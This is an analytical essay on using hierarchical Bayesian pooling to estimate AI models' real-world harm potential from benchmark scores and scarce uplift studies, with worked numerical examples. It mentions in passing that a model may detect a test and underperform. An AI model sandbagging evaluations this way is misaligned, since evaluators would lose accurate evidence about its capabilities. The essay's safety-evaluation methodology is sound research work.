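# Hierarchical Bayesian pooling of AI capability evidence across threat domains when anchor studies are few

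## Cheap tests, expensive studies and the shortage of anchors

Hierarchical Bayesian pooling is a statistical method for estimating several related quantities together, so that the estimate for a quantity with little data can also use data about the others. In artificial intelligence (AI) safety testing, these quantities are the links between an AI model's results on cheap tests and the serious harm that the model could do or help someone do. Each area of possible harm, such as biology, chemistry, cyber attack or autonomous operation, is a threat domain with its own link. Direct evidence about these links is scarce in most domains, which is why evidence from other domains would be useful.

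Before releasing a model, a developer would like to claim that the model's expected outcome in a domain is below a stated threshold of harm. This is an inability claim. The outcome is success on a realistic, threat-relevant task, either by the model alone or by people using it. Nobody can measure this for every new model, so evaluators mostly rely on a proxy, meaning a cheap, repeatable test such as a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule). An anchor study is an expensive, high-fidelity study that measures the outcome itself for a model that also has a proxy score. With enough anchors, an analyst can estimate the proxy–outcome relation, the line or curve that converts a proxy score into an expected outcome within one domain. The analyst can then estimate a new model's expected outcome from its proxy score alone.

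*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for evaluating misuse: automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. Automated assessments are proxies, and uplift trials are the usual anchors when the concern is what people might do with a model.

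### One case from biology, one from cyber

The Virology Capabilities Test is a proxy from biology, with 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and the latest large language models (the systems behind chatbots) scored 55% to 61%. Novices who took the test with the help of language models scored only 28%, though not necessarily with the same models. The test does not directly measure the outcome, which is whether a novice with a model can do the laboratory work. A 153-person wet-lab trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found no significant improvement on its main tasks. A model's test score of 60% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a novice using it succeeds in the laboratory.

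In cyber security, CyberGym is a proxy with 1,507 tasks. In each, the model searches unfamiliar open-source software for a flaw and writes an input that triggers it, and a program checks the result. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1%. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides evidence from real work with the same model. It studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US technology firms early access. These firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The effect is large and the task is realistic, but the study is an awkward anchor because access was not assigned at random and finding flaws in one's own code is different from breaking into someone else's.

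Each case gives, at best, one point on a graph of outcome against proxy score. Any number of lines pass through one point.

### What a cheap test can and cannot rule out

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends the use of proxies despite these wide gaps. SecureBio is the non-profit that developed the virology test. The paper ranks "evals", tests of a model's capability that run on a computer, above theoretical argument but below real-world uplift studies, with actual incidents at the top. SecureBio estimates that developing an eval costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to detect an effect costs millions. Running the eval on the next model costs a fraction of what it cost to develop.

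Evals can also help rule out a risk. If evaluators have tried hard to get the best out of a model and it still lacks knowledge that some attack requires, they can be more confident that it doesn't pose that risk. SecureBio warns that wrongly ruling out a catastrophic risk is far worse than raising a false alarm. A score can be too low because the testers didn't give the model the right tools or because the model detected the test and underperformed, and too high because the answers leaked into the training data. SecureBio also concedes that the link between eval scores and potential for harm is poorly understood.

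It has also become harder to rule out a dangerous capability because a model scores low. In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published the lessons one organiser drew from the 153-person trial. The organiser writes that companies used to be able to point out that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but that models now beat experts on most of them. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its model Beam a score of 48.5% on a molecular biology test where 33% is already above the median expert. The report cautions that scores on this test do not establish whether a model improves anyone's experimental work.

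When a model fails a test outright, a claim that it can't do the task requires only knowing that models which fail the test also fail at the task. When the model scores high, the claim depends on how test scores relate quantitatively to real outcomes, which has to be estimated from anchor studies. SecureBio likewise concludes that a few well-designed uplift studies could anchor a much larger and cheaper programme of evals.

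### Why anchors are few

Even a very small anchor study takes a lot of work. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They had about three days to insert foreign DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt the gap narrowed to four against three, and the final check by mass spectrometry confirmed the protein for three with ChatGPT and two without.

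The team called this a pilot and did not claim an effect. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, and the control group did so well that the task left little room to detect any uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should aim to describe in detail how people use the model, since formal significance tests make little sense at this scale. SecureBio considers small experiments of this general kind hardly better than anecdotes. The disagreement matters less for pooling than it might seem, because a statistical model can include a ten-person study as long as it also accounts for the uncertainty of the result.

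The larger trial needed $1.9 million and the dedicated work of four people for more than a year, including pilots, ethics approval and the recruitment of 153 novices. SecureBio describes a "cost cliff" between evals and studies like this. METR's author disagrees and considers talent the main barrier, especially people who can run the operation. The author estimates that LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million, more than the trial, and adds that benchmarks soon stop being useful as models master them. Both can be right. Building a good benchmark may cost as much as running a trial, but the benchmark can then be used on the next model almost for free, whereas a later trial needs new participants.

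Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that any study of this sort takes weeks to months, and say that running one for every release is not viable. An author at METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies run in between. This proposal assumes that a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which is not true of models whose weights anyone can download.

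Uplift studies also face obstacles other than cost. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such studies and found that recruitment was a recurring problem. Real attackers do not volunteer, so researchers enrol students or professionals with different motives. Specialists are also expensive, and one interviewee who wanted lawyers settled for law students. The choice of participants matters because uplift may depend on what users already know, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes. An anchor study run with novices therefore does not establish what a half-trained biologist could do.

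The model may also change in the middle of a study. One interviewee saw the "same" model begin to refuse more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Control participants can cheat by using a chatbot at home. If reviewers ask for results on another model, researchers have to recruit a new group to rerun the study. Users also get better at using AI, so even an accurate anchor becomes outdated. Finally, a study has to fix one route to harm, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

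### How many anchors there are

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, tabulated nine public evaluations of people attempting harmful tasks with a language model. Six concern biology, one covers chemistry and biology together, one uses questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and one is a cyber exercise that Meta ran with 62 volunteers. None covers autonomous operation. The table gives no sample size for four of the nine, and most of the evaluations scored written plans or answers.

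Several studies can be added to that list. The biology studies are the Los Alamos pilot, the 153-person trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices worked on computer-based tasks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Nobody carried out the plans, and experts graded them without knowing who had used a model. The cyber studies are *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which compares a single novice using an AI tool with 29 earlier competition entrants, and Mosk's observational study from November 2026. In the same month, Reflection AI reported a 20-person planning trial, without laboratory work, that found no significant difference between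 Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3.

A generous count gives about a dozen studies that bear on biology, three each on chemistry and cyber, and two on radiological and nuclear harm. Counting only controlled comparisons in which people verifiably carried out the task leaves at least two for biology and Meta's for cyber. These figures are minimums because developers report some trials only in the safety documents that accompany a model, and others are never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published.

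Vaccaro and colleagues propose using such results to fit a regression, an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, with a different set of benchmarks for each domain. Human trials would then serve as spot checks. But even a straight line has two unknowns, its height and its slope, so a line fitted to two anchors passes through both exactly, whether or not it predicts well. Estimating its error would take at least a third anchor, which would be hard to get in most domains.

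### Priors, posteriors and credible intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is before the data come in. The data shift plausibility towards the values that fit them well, and the result is the posterior. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown with 95% probability, given the model and the data. In the first attempts at Los Alamos, novices with ChatGPT succeeded three times in five and novices without it succeeded once in five. If every success rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally plausible beforehand, the 95% credible intervals would be about 22% to 88% with ChatGPT and about 4% to 64% without it. These intervals overlap so much that the study settles very little. Good earlier evidence would have justified a more concentrated prior and usually produced a narrower interval, and pooling uses the other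 domains as that evidence.

### Three ways to use anchors from several domains

In an invented example, a developer wants to claim that novices using a new model would succeed at a realistic task in the target domain, D, less than 20% of the time. The developer accepts the claim only if the whole 95% credible interval lies below 20%. Domain D has a single small anchor study, of an older model with the same proxy score as the new one. Domains A, B and C have more anchors. The table gives the success rate estimated from each domain's anchors at the new model's proxy score, with its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error).

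| Domain | Estimated success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 3 points |
| B | 12% | 4 points |
| C | 16% | 4 points |
| D | 24% | 10 points |

The developer can analyse each domain alone. This assumes that the differences between domains could be of any size, so A, B and C carry no information about D. With a prior that favours no value, the interval for D runs from about 4% to 44%, and the claim fails. The claim would probably fail for almost any model, because one small study seldom gives a narrow enough interval.

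Merging all the anchors assumes the opposite, that every study measures the same success rate, whatever its domain. Weighting each domain by its precision gives a common estimate of about 12%, with an interval of 8% to 16%. The claim now passes comfortably, but the only study of D supplies just 4% of the weight behind that estimate.

There is some reason to doubt that real domains are so alike. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated 69% of the model-assisted work in the chemical domain and 68% in the radiological domain as expert-level, yet only the radiological domain met the criteria for material uplift. If the expert rating is treated as a rough proxy, nearly equal scores went with different outcomes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that evaluators must assess each domain independently, but their data don't establish this. With 35 to 47 people in each group, a significant result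 in one domain and none in another can easily arise by chance. METR's author instead takes the biology trial as informative about many kinds of threat, partly because benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains. This correlation is weak support for merging domains, because two proxies can rise together while converting into outcomes at quite different rates.

Partial pooling assumes that domains differ, but by a limited amount that the analysis can estimate. It treats the domains' true success rates as scattered around a common average. It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that we have no prior reason to expect one domain's rate to be higher or lower than another's. Each domain's estimate then moves from its own anchor results towards the average. This shrinkage is strongest where a domain's own evidence is weakest, which here means D. How far D moves depends on the between-domain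 standard deviation, τ (tau), which measures how much the domains truly differ. A τ of zero reproduces the merged analysis, and a very large τ comes close to analysing D alone. For values in between, the estimate for D lies between 12% and 24%, and the upper end of its interval can fall on either side of the 20% threshold.

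## How the hierarchical model combines domains

A statistical model with three layers determines how far D's estimate should move towards the other domains. The bottom layer describes the error in each anchor study, the middle layer gives each domain its own line, and the top layer describes how much the lines differ between domains.

### The three layers

A straight line through success rates eventually runs below 0% or above 100%, so analysts convert the rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 27% becomes about −1 and 5% becomes about −3. If r participants succeed and f fail, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly √(1/r + 1/f). The Los Alamos result of three successes in five gives log-odds of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.91.

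In the bottom layer, the log-odds that a study measures, y, equal the true log-odds for that study, θ (theta), plus sampling error:

y = θ + sampling error

The middle layer connects the true log-odds to the proxy score x of the AI model that the study used. For a study in domain d,

θ = α_d + β_d × (x − x₀) + residual

Here x₀ is the proxy score of the AI model under review, β_d is the slope of the domain's line, and α_d is the line's height at x₀. The residual, which has standard deviation ψ (psi), accounts for how far a study's result would fall from the line even with unlimited participants. These gaps arise because studies in a domain use different tasks and time limits, and because two AI models with the same score can differ in how much they help.

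The top layer treats the domains' lines as draws from a common distribution:

α_d ~ Normal(μ, τ²) and β_d ~ Normal(μ_β, τ_β²)

The domains' heights follow a bell curve with average μ (mu) and standard deviation τ (tau), and their slopes vary around an average of their own. The domains borrow information from one another only through this layer, and without it the analyst would have a separate regression for each domain.

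Medical statisticians use almost the same structure. *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) predicts a drug's effect on survival from its effect on an earlier measure such as tumour response, with treatment classes in place of threat domains.

### Why the line starts from the score under review

Subtracting x₀ changes the meaning of the intercept α_d, but not the line itself. The slope term is zero at x = x₀, so α_d is the expected outcome at the score of interest. Without the subtraction, α_d would be the expected outcome for an AI model with a proxy score of zero, which is not of interest here. The inability claim about D is then simply that α_D lies below the threshold.

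Centring also determines the score at which τ measures the spread between domains. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that the AI model under review scores 60, and that an analyst pools uncentred lines, setting τ to 0.3 for their heights at a score of zero. If the slopes differ between domains with a standard deviation of just 0.02 per point, the standard deviation between domains at 60 is √(0.3² + (60 × 0.02)²), or about 1.24. That is about four times the spread the analyst meant to assume.

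Each domain has its own proxy, and a score of 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test isn't comparable to 60% on CyberGym. One solution is to express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same list of AI models. The analyst can then centre every domain's line on the standardised score of the AI model under review in the target domain, D. α_A becomes the expected success rate in domain A of an AI model whose standardised score on A's proxy equals the reviewed model's on D's proxy. If the next AI model has a different score, the analyst has to recalculate every α_d, and τ may change too, because lines that are close together at one score can be far apart at another.

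α_d describes the average AI model with a given score. If the claim is about the peculiarities of one AI model as well, the analyst has to add ψ² to the variance of the prediction.

### The shrinkage weight

Suppose first that μ and τ are known. There are then two pieces of information about α_d. One is the estimate from the domain's own anchors, a, with standard error s. The other is the common distribution, which puts α_d near μ, give or take τ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves, which adds their exponents:

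−½ × [(a − α_d)²/s² + (α_d − μ)²/τ²]

Collecting the terms in α_d gives another bell curve. Its precision (one divided by its variance) is the sum of the two precisions, 1/s² + 1/τ². Its centre is the average of a and μ, each weighted by its precision:

(a/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² turns this into

pooled estimate = (1 − w) × a + w × μ, where w = s²/(s² + τ²)

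The shrinkage weight w is the share of the distance from a to μ that the estimate moves. The variance of the pooled estimate is (1 − w) × s², so w is also the share of s² that pooling removes. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) gives both formulas for groups with unequal errors, as is the case here.

The estimate moves halfway if s equals τ, and 94% of the way if s is four times τ. The weight is therefore large when the domain's own evidence is poor or when the analyst believes the domains are similar. Having few participants raises s, and so does residual scatter, because a single study may fall far from its domain's line.

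s also increases with distance from x₀. A slope can't be estimated from a single anchor, so if the study used a weaker AI model, the analyst has to borrow the slope from other domains to adjust the result to x₀. For example, if a study's result is −0.5 with a standard error of 1.2 at a score one unit below x₀, and slopes average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate at x₀ is +0.3 with a standard error of √(1.2² + 0.5²), or 1.3. The domain then borrows from the others for its height as well as its slope.

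In practice μ is also unknown and must be estimated. A domain's own estimate differs from μ because of estimation error, with standard deviation s, and because the domain's true value differs from the average, with standard deviation τ. Its variance around μ is therefore s² + τ², and the best estimate of μ weights each domain by 1/(s² + τ²). The remaining uncertainty about μ increases the variance of the pooled estimate by w² times the variance of the estimate of μ.

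### The four domains at τ = 0.3

The invented example needs figures on the log-odds scale, so the ones below replace the earlier percentages. The threshold is −1, a success rate of about 27%. The developer accepts the claim if the one-sided 95% upper bound on α_D, the value that α_D falls below with 95% probability, is less than −1. D still has its one small study.

If sampling is the only source of error, the standard error of 0.4 in A, B and C corresponds to about 115 to 165 participants per domain, six or seven of whom succeed. That is close to the size of the 153-person biology trial, so the example is optimistic about how much data these three domains have. D's standard error of 1.2 is larger than that of the five-person ChatGPT group at Los Alamos.

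On its own, D has an estimate of −0.5, or 38%, and an upper bound of −0.5 + 1.645 × 1.2 = +1.47, or 81%, so the claim fails by a wide margin.

Here we assume that τ is 0.3, although that choice needs its own justification. We also use a flat prior on μ, which favours no value. A, B and C each have a weight of 1/(0.16 + 0.09) = 4 in the estimate of μ, while D has a weight of 1/(1.44 + 0.09) = 0.65. The weighted average is −2.87, with a standard deviation of 1/√12.65 = 0.28.

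D's shrinkage weight is 1.44/1.53 = 0.94, so its pooled estimate is 0.06 × (−0.5) + 0.94 × (−2.87) = −2.73, or 6%. The variance is the sum of 0.06 × 1.44 = 0.085 from D itself (calculated before rounding the 0.06) and 0.94² × 0.28² = 0.070 from uncertainty about μ, which gives a standard deviation of 0.39. The upper bound is −2.73 + 1.645 × 0.39 = −2.08, or 11%, so the claim passes.

| Domain | Own estimate (standard error) | Shrinkage weight | Pooled estimate (standard deviation) | Upper bound alone | Upper bound pooled |
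|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.2 (0.4) | 0.64 | −2.99 (0.30) | −2.54 | −2.50 |
| B | −3.0 (0.4) | 0.64 | −2.92 (0.30) | −2.34 | −2.42 |
| C | −2.8 (0.4) | 0.64 | −2.85 (0.30) | −2.14 | −2.35 |
| D | −0.5 (1.2) | 0.94 | −2.73 (0.39) | +1.47 | −2.08 |

Pooling barely changes the bounds for A, B and C, and A's gets slightly worse because pooling raises its low estimate. Nearly all the benefit goes to D. Allowing for residual scatter in the new AI model (ψ = 0.3) would raise D's bound only to −1.92.

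The evidence behind D's new estimate is mostly about other domains. D's own study counts for 11% of it, including its small influence on μ. Hardly any result from that study could have prevented the claim. With the same standard error, the study would have needed log-odds of about 9.6, a success rate above 99.99%, to push the upper bound past −1. This is because a τ of 0.3 already constrains D tightly, and a ten-person study is too small to shift the estimate much. With an average of −2.87, that τ places 95% of all domains between success rates of about 3% and 9%, far below the threshold of 27%.

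### Predicting a domain without anchors

The same hierarchical model also predicts the height for a fifth domain that has a proxy but no anchors. The best guess is the average, −2.87. The variance of this prediction is the uncertainty about μ plus the variation between domains, 0.079 + 0.09 = 0.169, so the standard deviation is 0.41. The upper bound is −2.19, or 10%, and a claim about this domain also passes.

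The claim about the fifth domain passes by a wider margin than the claim about D, because the only study of D gave a worrying result and the fifth domain has no study. Without its study, D's prediction would have been −3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.42, based on A, B and C alone. The study reduced the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.39 and raised the upper bound from −2.32 to −2.08.

Adding more domains reduces uncertainty about the average, μ, but the fifth domain could still differ from that average. Even if the analyst had enough domains to know μ exactly, the fifth domain's standard deviation could not fall below τ without anchors from that domain.

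### Where shrinkage comes from

Shrinkage gained acceptance through a theorem in Stein (1956), *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*. Stein considered several unknown means, each measured once with the same error. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. He proved that with three or more means, another rule has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true means are. He argued informally that error adds spread, so measurements tend to lie further than the true means from any point chosen in advance. Shrinking the measurements toward that point corrects for this.

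Stein later published a simple version of the rule with Willard James, and Morris and Lysy apply it to ten New York hospitals. Each hospital has an index of success in heart bypass operations, scaled so that the state average is near 0 and the standard error is 1. The rule moves every index 69% of the way to 0. The highest index drops from 2.05 to 0.64, and the estimated total squared error falls from 10 to about 4.5.

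However, the theorem is about the total error. Stein noted that the presence of other means can't make it easier to estimate one particular mean, so a lower total has to come with larger errors for some. He worked out a bad case, in which one mean lies far from all the others. When the number of means, n, is large, the bias in the estimate of that one mean can add about n/4 to its expected squared error, which would be 1 without shrinkage. Stein thought this might be intolerable for certain purposes. A threat domain much more dangerous than the rest would be such a case.

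Unequal errors weaken the guarantee further. Morris and Lysy explain that when errors are very unequal, a rule that keeps Stein's guarantee can shrink the noisiest estimates less than the precise ones. The hierarchical model more sensibly moves D, the noisiest estimate, furthest. But its advantage then holds only on average over domains drawn from the top layer, not for every possible set of true values. Pooling D with A, B and C therefore relies on that layer being roughly right.

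*Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) showed how a layered prior produces shrinkage and extended the method from single means to whole regression lines. Its example closely resembles the problem of proxies and outcomes. Twenty-two American colleges wanted to predict students' grades from four admission tests, and each college had its own regression. Melvin Novick and colleagues fitted the regressions to data from 1968 and used them to predict the grades of 1969. With all the data, 105 to 739 students per college, pooling cut the mean squared error only from 0.560 to 0.550. With a random quarter of the students, pooling cut it from 0.621 to 0.560, the same error as separate regressions on the full data.

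Pooling helped most when data were scarce, which is encouraging. But even the quarter sample had at least 26 students in each of 22 colleges, and colleges probably resemble each other more than biology resembles cyber attack. Lindley and Smith warned repeatedly that the method suits only cases where exchangeability is realistic. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling a thanksgiving themed post* (2022) recounts that the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, in the discussion of their paper, questioned whether it ever was. According to the post, statisticians in earlier decades saw pooling as a big step that needed strong reasons from the subject matter.

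Most textbooks now use the example from Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981), in which eight schools each ran an experiment on coaching for the SAT, the American college entrance test. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors from 9 to 18 (data reprinted in *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions*, 2021). If the true gains had a standard deviation of 5 points across schools, the formulas above would reduce the top school's estimate from 28 points to about 10.

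Most readers would accept that correction, since the best of eight noisy results is probably partly due to luck. Lowering the estimate is also the cautious choice for a coaching course. In D, however, the highest result is a warning, so lowering the estimate is less cautious.

### When pooling makes D worse

Whether pooling improves the estimate for a domain depends on the domain's true value. Pooling reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces bias, which grows with the distance between the true value and the centre towards which the estimate moves. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) compares these two errors for a single group. If the estimate moves all the way to a fixed centre, pooling reduces the expected squared error only when the square of that distance is smaller than the variance of the group's own estimate.

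The same comparison works for a partial move. The pooled estimate has an expected squared error of (1 − w)² × s² + w² × distance², and this is below s² when

distance² < s² + 2τ²

Lindley and Smith obtained the same limit for the average over all groups. For domain D, s² + 2τ² is 1.44 + 0.18 = 1.62, so the distance between the true α_D and the centre has to be less than √1.62, or about 1.27. If the centre is fixed at −2.87, pooling improves the estimate as long as the true α_D is below about −1.60.

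The threshold is −1. If the claim about D is false, the true value lies outside the region where pooling helps, and D's own small study would be closer to the truth on average. With a true value of exactly −1, pooled estimates would average about −2.76, and their expected squared error would be more than twice that of the study alone. This possibility has a negligible probability under the hierarchical model, since −1 is more than six times τ away from the centre. But that is the analyst's assumption, and the anchors in A, B and C can't show that it holds for D.

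### Tasks within domains

A domain contains many tasks, but an anchor study usually covers one or two, so the model can include an extra layer for tasks. Each task in domain d has its own height, which is α_d plus a task effect, and the task effects within a domain have a standard deviation ω. Tasks are nested in domains because a task in biology doesn't occur in cybersecurity.

The extra layer weakens the evidence about a domain, as it should. If ω is 0.6 and D's study used a single task, the standard error for the domain as a whole rises from 1.2 to √(1.44 + 0.36) = 1.34. The standard error rises more in the larger domains. In A, a standard error of 0.4 from one task becomes 0.72, and recruiting more people for the same task would never bring it below 0.6. Spreading the same participants over four tasks would reduce it to about 0.5.

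The average over tasks may also be the wrong quantity to predict, because an attacker can choose the easiest task. With an ω of 0.6, about one task in twenty lies at least one unit above its domain's average. A developer who wants to rule out harm by any route needs a prediction for each task, and these are less certain than the prediction for the domain.

Benchmarks have the same nested structure, with questions in place of participants. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) proposes a hierarchical model in which estimates for tasks with few questions draw on data from the other tasks. In the paper's simulation, two AI models answer three sets of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. They get identical results on the two large sets, but on the small one model B gets 115 right and model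 A gets 100. B's true accuracy on that set is 2.5 percentage points higher. An analysis without pooling finds no clear difference in average accuracy, while the hierarchical model correctly favours B.

The success depends heavily on the priors. For each AI model, they carry as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task, and they set A's accuracy at 50% and B's at 52.5% before any data come in. On the small set, the prior outweighs the real answers by twenty to one. A and B score the same on the two large sets, yet the hierarchical model still rates B higher. The simulation shows how a strong prior narrows an interval, but it is weak evidence that the data alone could have shown which AI model is more accurate.

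### Model families across domains

AI models come in families, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, whose members share much of their design and training. One family may give novices more practical help than its benchmark scores suggest, and it may do so in every domain. Unlike tasks, families aren't nested in domains, because the same family can appear in all of them. Statisticians call such factors crossed. The hierarchical model gets a family effect γ_f (gamma), so that the expected log-odds at x₀ for family f in domain d are

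α_d + γ_f

The family effects follow their own normal distribution, centred on zero. An analyst can add a term for families that are unusually helpful in only one domain.

Estimating separate domain and family effects is useful only if studies link the families and the domains. If every anchor in A, B and C used family 1 and D's anchor used family 2, a high result in D would fit equally well whether D is a dangerous domain or family 2 is unusually helpful, because adding any number to the domain effect α_D and subtracting it from the family effect γ₂ leaves the prediction for every study unchanged.

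The software will still return an estimate for each effect. Given μ, the hierarchical model splits the excess in D's result between the domain and family effects in proportion to their prior variances. If the analyst assumes the same standard deviation for families as for domains, each effect gets half of the part not attributed to error. If the assumed standard deviation for families is twice as large, the family effect gets four times as much as the domain effect. The assessment of a new AI model from family 1 would then depend on a ratio that the anchors provide no information about.

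Public anchor studies could easily differ in both domain and developer. The Los Alamos pilot in biology used a model from OpenAI, while Mosk's study in cyber security was about one from Anthropic. With only these two studies, nobody could tell how much of a difference in results came from the domains and how much from the companies' models.

Lindley and Smith saw it as an advantage of the Bayesian approach that it runs into no technical trouble when the parameters cannot be distinguished from the data alone. If the prior is a genuine probability distribution, so is the posterior. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that priors can produce estimates for parts of a data set that no observation links, but that these estimates are not evidence about the difference between the parts.

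Hardy and colleagues use data from a public leaderboard with nine benchmarks, 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets an AI model use tools and act. The leaderboard has no results for most combinations of these. The results are still linked across benchmarks because nine AI models appear on every benchmark, one scaffold appears on eight, and a second shared scaffold connects the ninth to the rest. If each AI model had taken only one benchmark, they could not have separated its general ability from its aptitude for that benchmark.

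A simple version of the condition has been proved using a graph. The graph has a point for each family and each domain, and a line joins two points whenever a study covers that pair. Along any line, raising the domain's effect means lowering the family's effect by the same amount to keep their sum the same. If the lines connect all the points, the shift must be the same size everywhere, and fixing the overall average removes it. The data then determine every difference between domains and between families. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece can shift on its own, so the data don't determine differences between pieces.

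In the example, one study of family 2 in A would be enough to connect D to the other domains, but the answer would be imprecise. If that study had a standard error of 0.9, like that of the five-person group at Los Alamos, the direct comparison between D and A would have a standard error of √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5. One study of each pair also could not show whether family 2 is helpful everywhere or only in D, because that difference can't be distinguished from residual scatter. Separating the two would take repeated studies of the same pairs.

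The cheapest way to create links is to plan for each new anchor study to include an AI model that an earlier study in another domain used. This is possible only while the older model is still available.

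## The prior on how much domains differ

The claim about domain D passed because the calculation set τ, the between-domain standard deviation, to 0.3. Nothing so far justifies that value. An analyst can instead estimate τ from the anchors, but four domains contain so little information about τ that its prior largely determines the answer.

### The same anchors at three values of τ

The table below varies only τ. For each value, the second column gives the range of success rates that would contain 95% of domains if the average were 5%.

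| τ | Range of 95% of domains | D's shrinkage weight | D's estimate | D's upper bound | Claim (threshold −1, or 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% to 9% | 0.94 | −2.73 (6%) | −2.08 (11%) | passes |
| 0.75 | 1% to 19% | 0.72 | −2.10 (11%) | −0.92 (28%) | narrowly fails |
| 1.5 | 0.3% to 50% | 0.39 | −1.30 (21%) | +0.33 (58%) | clearly fails |

A larger τ weakens the claim because it gives more weight to D's own worrying result, which raises the estimate. It also makes the other domains less informative about D, so the standard deviation of the estimate grows from 0.39 to 0.99. As τ rises from 0.3 to 0.75, the two effects raise the bound by similar amounts, and the verdict changes just below 0.75.

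A larger τ is the cautious choice here only because D's study gave a high result. If the study had given log-odds of −5 with the same standard error, D's bound would be −2.57 at τ = 0.3 and −3.03 without pooling. Assuming that domains differ more would then have made it easier for the claim to pass.

### Why a few domains hardly inform τ

Each domain's true height is a single draw from the common distribution, so recruiting more people in domain A would measure A's height more precisely but wouldn't add another draw. Even if all four heights were known exactly, the standard 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times their standard deviation. The upper end would be 6.3 times with three domains and 2.9 times with five, and bringing it below 1.5 times would take about twenty.

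Real anchors also contain error. If the true values for A, B and C were identical, their estimates would still scatter with a standard deviation of 0.4. A τ of 0.3 would raise that to 0.5, a difference too small to detect from three estimates. D's estimate is even less informative about τ, because a τ of 0.3 would raise its expected scatter only from 1.2 to 1.24.

*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) points out that data can never rule out a τ of zero, since error alone could have produced the differences between the estimates. In the example, the anchor results are most probable if τ is zero. They are 1.8 times as probable at τ = 0.3 as at 0.75, and four times as probable at 0.3 as at 1.5. This is mild evidence for a small τ, and a prior can easily outweigh it.

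### What the heterogeneity test shows

The standard test for differences between groups takes each domain's distance from the merged average, divides it by the domain's standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares:

Q = Σ (a_d − ā)² / s_d²

Here a_d is the domain's own estimate, s_d is its standard error, and ā = −2.91 is the average at τ = 0. Domains A, B and C together contribute 0.65 and D contributes 4.04, so Q is about 4.69. If all four domains were identical, Q would average 3 (the degrees of freedom, one less than the number of domains) and would be at least 4.69 about 20% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.20, which most analysts would report as no significant heterogeneity.

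That result doesn't justify a small τ. If τ were 0.75, a value at which the claim fails, the test would fail to reach 5% significance about half the time. The test also dilutes the most relevant comparison by including three domains that agree with one another. D differs from the average of the other three by 2.5 (standard error 1.22). A test of that difference alone gives p = 0.04, though neither p-value measures how large τ is.

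Q also gives an estimate of τ. The expected value of Q in the example is 3 + 13.4τ², and setting this equal to the observed 4.69 gives a moment estimate of about 0.35 for τ. Maximum likelihood, the other common approach, chooses the τ that makes the data most probable, which for the same four domains is zero.

### Why a single estimate of τ overstates precision

An analyst could insert either estimate into the formulas and continue as if τ were known. With τ = 0.35, D's upper bound is −1.95, or 12%. With τ = 0, it is −2.54, or 7%. Using τ = 0 repeats the merged analysis, now based on data that could not have shown that the domains are identical.

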